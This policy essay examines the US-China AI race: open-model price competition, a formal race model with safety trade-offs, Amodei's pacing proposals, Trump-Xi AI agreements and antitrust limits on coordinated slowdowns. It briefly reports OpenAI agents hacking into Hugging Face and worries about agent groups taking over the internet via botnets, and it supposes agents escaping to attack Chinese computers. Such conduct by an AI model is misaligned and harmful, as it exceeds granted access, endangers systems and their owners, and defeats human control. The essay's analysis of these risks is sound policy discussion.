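Chinese developers can put pressure on American companies without catching up with them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any business with enough chips can sell access to it, and competition between these sellers pushes the price towards the cost of running it. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the cost of GPT-4-level work has fallen from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models, particularly Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which made the rest of the market cut prices in 2024.

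DeepSeek has kept that role. On certain tests its V4 Pro costs four cents per task, less than a twentieth of the cost of GPT-5.5 and less than a fortieth of that of Claude Opus 4.8. Its cheap models can also be very good at particular jobs. In Moonshot's own results, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash came first on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, with 77.0 against 75.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Liang expects China to drive down the price of AI as it did with other manufactured goods, while the United States keeps its lead in capability for now.

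Chinese models accounted for 63% of the tokens that businesses used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the first week of July 2026, up from 4.5% in early 2025. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending after moving to the Chinese models Kimi and GLM, according to its chief executive, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler tasks.

But token counts are a poor measure of revenue. Closed developers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, before much of the Chinese growth. Businesses seem to use open models for large amounts of routine work and pay more for closed ones when quality matters. The strongest open models are also expensive to host. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold.

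American list prices have fallen too. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, and charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, the same as Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese competition may have contributed to the lower prices, but American companies also compete with one another, and Google's Gemini 4 models are also cheaper than Fable.

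Cheap models threaten American companies' plans to pay for AGI research out of revenue. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, published in August, discusses the fear that open models will erode closed developers' profit margins. Investors have reacted strongly to individual releases, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after Kimi K3 came out. Low prices also hurt Chinese developers, who need revenue to buy chips. Zhipu raised its prices several times in 2026 because demand was high, and its technical lead said it might have to raise them again.

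### Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June

In June 2026 Anthropic disabled worldwide access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a day later. A Reuters report carried by The Standard does not give Anthropic's reason, so it does not show whether the withdrawal was a safety decision, a commercial decision or the result of a government order.

Its effects are clearer. At a G7 summit that month, the leaders of Canada and France criticised over-reliance on American-controlled AI infrastructure. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, called the withdrawal "deeply regrettable" and stressed his company's commitment to open models. GLM-5.2 was fourth on Artificial Analysis's main ranking and cost about a sixth as much to run as closed American models. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion within weeks.

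It is hard to tell how much of this Zhipu owed to Anthropic. Its shares had been rising since January, and a strong, cheap model would have attracted investors in any month. By late November the shares had lost most of their value. Anthropic's models came back, and Mozilla's report included a list price for Fable 5 from August.

The withdrawal gave customers outside the United States a practical reason, unrelated to test scores, to choose open models. Anthropic could switch off Fable for everyone at once, but Zhipu can't disable copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. Most customers would still need a company with enough chips to run the model for them, but they could switch to another if that company stopped.

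## Does the rivalry leave room to slow down?

If Chinese developers are months behind, American companies could spend some of those months making their models safer and still stay ahead. Dario Amodei proposed something like this in September 2026. He called it pacing, meaning slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. President Trump objected that slowing down would help China, and Chinese state media objected that Amodei's plan would hold China back.

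### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why competitors might take risks that none of them wants. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

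A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

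s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
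| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, but they can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble.

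The last column is the closest to the United States and China, which know roughly where they stand. In that case the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ, the difference between its capability and the second team's. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to try as long as the leader's safety is no higher than:

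s = Δ / e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows 0.6. A leader can therefore maintain more safety if it extends its lead or if its rival minds less about losing. American controls on chip exports might extend the lead but also increase China's enmity. If both rose by a fifth, the leader could maintain no more safety than before.

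### Where the model fits badly

In the model, the race ends when one team wins, and only the winner's safety matters. Chinese developers have been matching American AI systems within months, so a second country's AGI would probably arrive soon after the first. The follower could cause a disaster even if the leader had been careful, so in this respect the model underestimates the danger.

But the model probably exaggerates how much a leader loses by prioritizing safety. It treats the teams' capabilities as independent, whereas Chinese developers learn from American ones, both by distilling their models and by seeing what is possible. If American companies slowed down, Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat too. The model also assumes that safety benefits a team only by avoiding disaster. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, a reader pointed out that developers may need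 some safety for their products to work, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

AI developers also compete with others in their own country. When Amodei explained Anthropic's training delay in November, he said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's closest competitors are therefore American. Pressure from OpenAI and Google probably limits Anthropic's caution more than Chinese competition does, though China is the usual argument against slowing down.

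### Amodei's case for pacing

In early 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead on safety. In May 2026, Anthropic's priority was still to extend the lead. It described two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened chip controls, disrupted distillation and adopted AI faster. In the other, the Chinese Communist Party is close to the frontier because American policymakers did too little.

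Anthropic then became more willing to slow down. Its first pledge, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Critics immediately asked why companies needed the government's help to stop work they could stop themselves.

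In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the group of OpenAI's agents that had hacked into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

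He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models could not deceive people or act independently in any serious way, because researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. By 2026 models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two before they reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and check that they were complying.

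In the model, evaluators could make a race worse by telling each company how capable its rivals were. But they could check a company's safety practices without publishing its capabilities. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report may help keep its capabilities from rivals as well as protect its commercial interests.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks developers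 can build it safely (Amodei, 2026).

Only the first of these reasons depends on China. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed this out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. If he would not, even a perfect treaty with China would not persuade him to stop.

### What the delays cost

In the second essay Amodei also announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. He wanted to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The table compares these delays, and some longer ones, with gaps of three and six months. Raschka measured a gap of about three months for Chinese open-weight models in December, and six months may be closer to the actual gap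 for the companies' private models.

| Delay | Days | Share of a three-month gap | Share of a six-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | 11 | 12% | 6% |
| Anthropic's delay | 42 | 46% | 23% |
| One 90-day wait, the longest Amodei wants the law to require | 90 | 99% | 49% |
| One year, the shorter slowdown Amodei hopes for | 365 | 4 times the gap | 2 times the gap |

These percentages are upper limits because they assume that a company stops improving altogether while its rivals continue at full speed. Anthropic delayed one training run and carried on with other research. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are right, the delay uses up very little of the lead but also gives safety researchers very little extra time.

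According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. Researchers could still work with older models in the meantime, so one wait would delay progress by much less than 90 days. But developers would have to wait again with every new frontier model, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

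Taking an extra year or two would use up the American lead, even if Amodei is right that it is six to twelve months. The plan therefore works only if China also slows down or export controls hold it back.

If the United States used up its whole lead, the two countries would be tied, and China would still have to pull ahead without a stronger American model to learn from. mtslive's newsletter essay *America First* asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone, since in its view no other country can produce a frontier model. Mowshowitz also thinks that Amodei underestimates the American lead, especially if it is judged by whether China would go on to push the frontier much further itself.

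A tie between US and Chinese developers would give defenders with early access to a leading model, as some had with Claude Mythos Preview, less time to fix software flaws before comparable models became widely available.

Outsiders can't easily check the delays either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, as a risk to investors. The company probably did move the training run, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the delay did not hold back the products it was selling that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before its stock market listing.

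### What a lead would win

Trump replied to Amodei the day after the first essay, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, likewise warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)).

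Later that month, Trump put the American lead at a year or a year and a half and said some people put it at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On those figures, Anthropic's six weeks would be between 6% and 12% of the lead. Trump claims a larger lead than Amodei but is less willing to give up any of it, so their disagreement can't be only about how close China is. Trump wants the lead for its own sake and doubts the danger. He called the companies' warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

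Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Factories, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances also decide how strong a country is. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make these irrelevant, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

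A small lead in AI matters most if AI speeds up its own development, because the leader could then widen the gap. But people would also be most likely to lose control of AI in that case, and extra time for safety research would be most valuable. If AI improves more gradually, a lead of a few months is unlikely to be decisive, and losing some of it would do little harm.

Other critics think pursuing a lead is itself the danger. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's winner-takes-all view makes conflict with China more likely, potentially over Taiwan. Amadori, responding to an earlier Amodei essay, argued that everybody will still have to cut corners if democracies band together to get ahead. The model partly supports this, since a leader in it is never completely safe when its lead is smaller than its rival's enmity.

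Chinese state media saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to keep China down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, although it may have come from state media. The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants export controls as well as cooperation on safety. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should help slow a race that the proposal is designed to make it lose.

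### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba all say they are pursuing AGI or superintelligence, but the Chinese government's main plans emphasise other goals. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for AGI. However, the Communist Party's Politburo did tell officials in April 2023 to attach importance to developing general AI.

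The allocation of money and chips in China also suggests that the government is not trying to reach AGI first. The national AI fund is small compared with American funding rounds and contributed little to DeepSeek's first round, and Huawei did not give DeepSeek priority for chips. If the government were trying to get there first, it would probably direct much more money and many more chips to the country's best research companies.

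This evidence is incomplete, because China can also help its developers through cheap electricity, local governments and state-owned customers, and a government could keep an AGI project secret. Beijing is also funding a domestic chip industry, which would help in a race for AGI, but it has reason to do this anyway to end its dependence on American suppliers. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy with a licence, and that it was probably many years behind in making its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

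The Chinese government is probably not racing for AGI the way OpenAI is, though some Chinese companies are, and it does not want foreigners to shut them out. If so, a slowdown at the frontier would hurt the government less than American politicians assume, because it could keep spreading existing AI through the economy. It could also restrain developers more easily than Washington could, since the party has great power over private companies. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, expects AGI to have no critical point. If he is right, neither he nor the government would have an obvious moment to decide that China was in a race after all.

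### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The governments put little about AI in writing, but Trump and his officials said more.

| Meeting | In writing | Said only |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents | Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" |
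| November | The Chinese account of Xi's remarks says that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control | Trump announced "joint guardrails", and Bessent announced an agreement on military AI |

The September commitments are the firmest. They appear in a White House fact sheet, along with the leaders' agreement to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump uses the new term for AI as a whole, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems far beyond human ability. CBS News reported that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the incident channel and the November dialogue in its own statement.

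A channel for the US and China to explain AI incidents to each other would be useful even if neither country slowed down. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked computers in China, Beijing might suspect the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But such a channel would only limit the damage from an incident, and would not affect how fast anyone builds the next model.

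The November promises were vaguer. Trump told reporters on 20 November that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails, but neither government announced what these would be or when negotiations would begin (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The plan for joint guardrails was still a clear change from September, when he had written that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. At the 20 November event he also repeated his slogan as "Whoever wins SI wins".

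Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". The Chinese account of the meeting, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), gives only Xi's general statement that AI must always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and whether a person who approves an AI's plan in seconds counts as involved. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

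On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new US rule limiting Chinese access to advanced chips took effect, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thought the United States wanted the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Amodei wants roughly what Cui described, and he praised the incident channel in his second essay.

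### Antitrust law and the race at home

American companies could ease some of the pressure by slowing down together, but US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. If several companies agreed to hold back better models, customers could argue that they were restricting supply, as a cartel does, and sue for three times their losses. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

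David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right about a company that slows down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI have each done for a few weeks, but wrong about a joint limit, which would stop a cautious company from losing customers to a less cautious one. Sacks also suggested that companies were worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That could well be one of their motives, and it would make them more careful even without an agreement.

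Six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and a president's encouragement does not by itself exempt competitors from antitrust law. Companies can more easily defend a shared safety test than an agreement about how fast to improve their models. OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits to superintelligence is closer to an agreement about speed.

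Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with one another. Amodei's proposed legislation would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and ban training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. It would also slow Anthropic's closest rivals, which no agreement with China could do.

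### What would settle the question

By keeping their strongest models private, OpenAI and Anthropic are unintentionally testing how much Chinese progress depends on access to American models. If Chinese developers slow down because they have no new American models to learn from, American companies can slow down for more months than they are ahead without losing their lead. If Chinese progress continues at the same rate, a unilateral slowdown would shorten the lead by nearly a day for each day it lasted. Researchers would need to follow Chinese models' scores on private tests for perhaps a year to tell which is happening.

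A delay also has to improve safety to be worthwhile. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The company could publish what it fixed during the six weeks and let its embedded evaluators confirm the dates and the improvements. If it solved no important problem in that time, the case for short delays would be weak even if they had no downside. If OpenAI and Google used the delay to get ahead, that would suggest that the race among American companies leaves little room to slow down.

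The United States has not offered China a written limit on capability or training, so it is untested whether Beijing would sign one while American chip controls remain in place. A limit would also need inspection. Epoch AI has estimated the computing power of a data centre in Ulanqab from outside, so neither country could easily hide its largest sites. But outsiders can't tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and neither government has said whether it would let inspectors in to find out.
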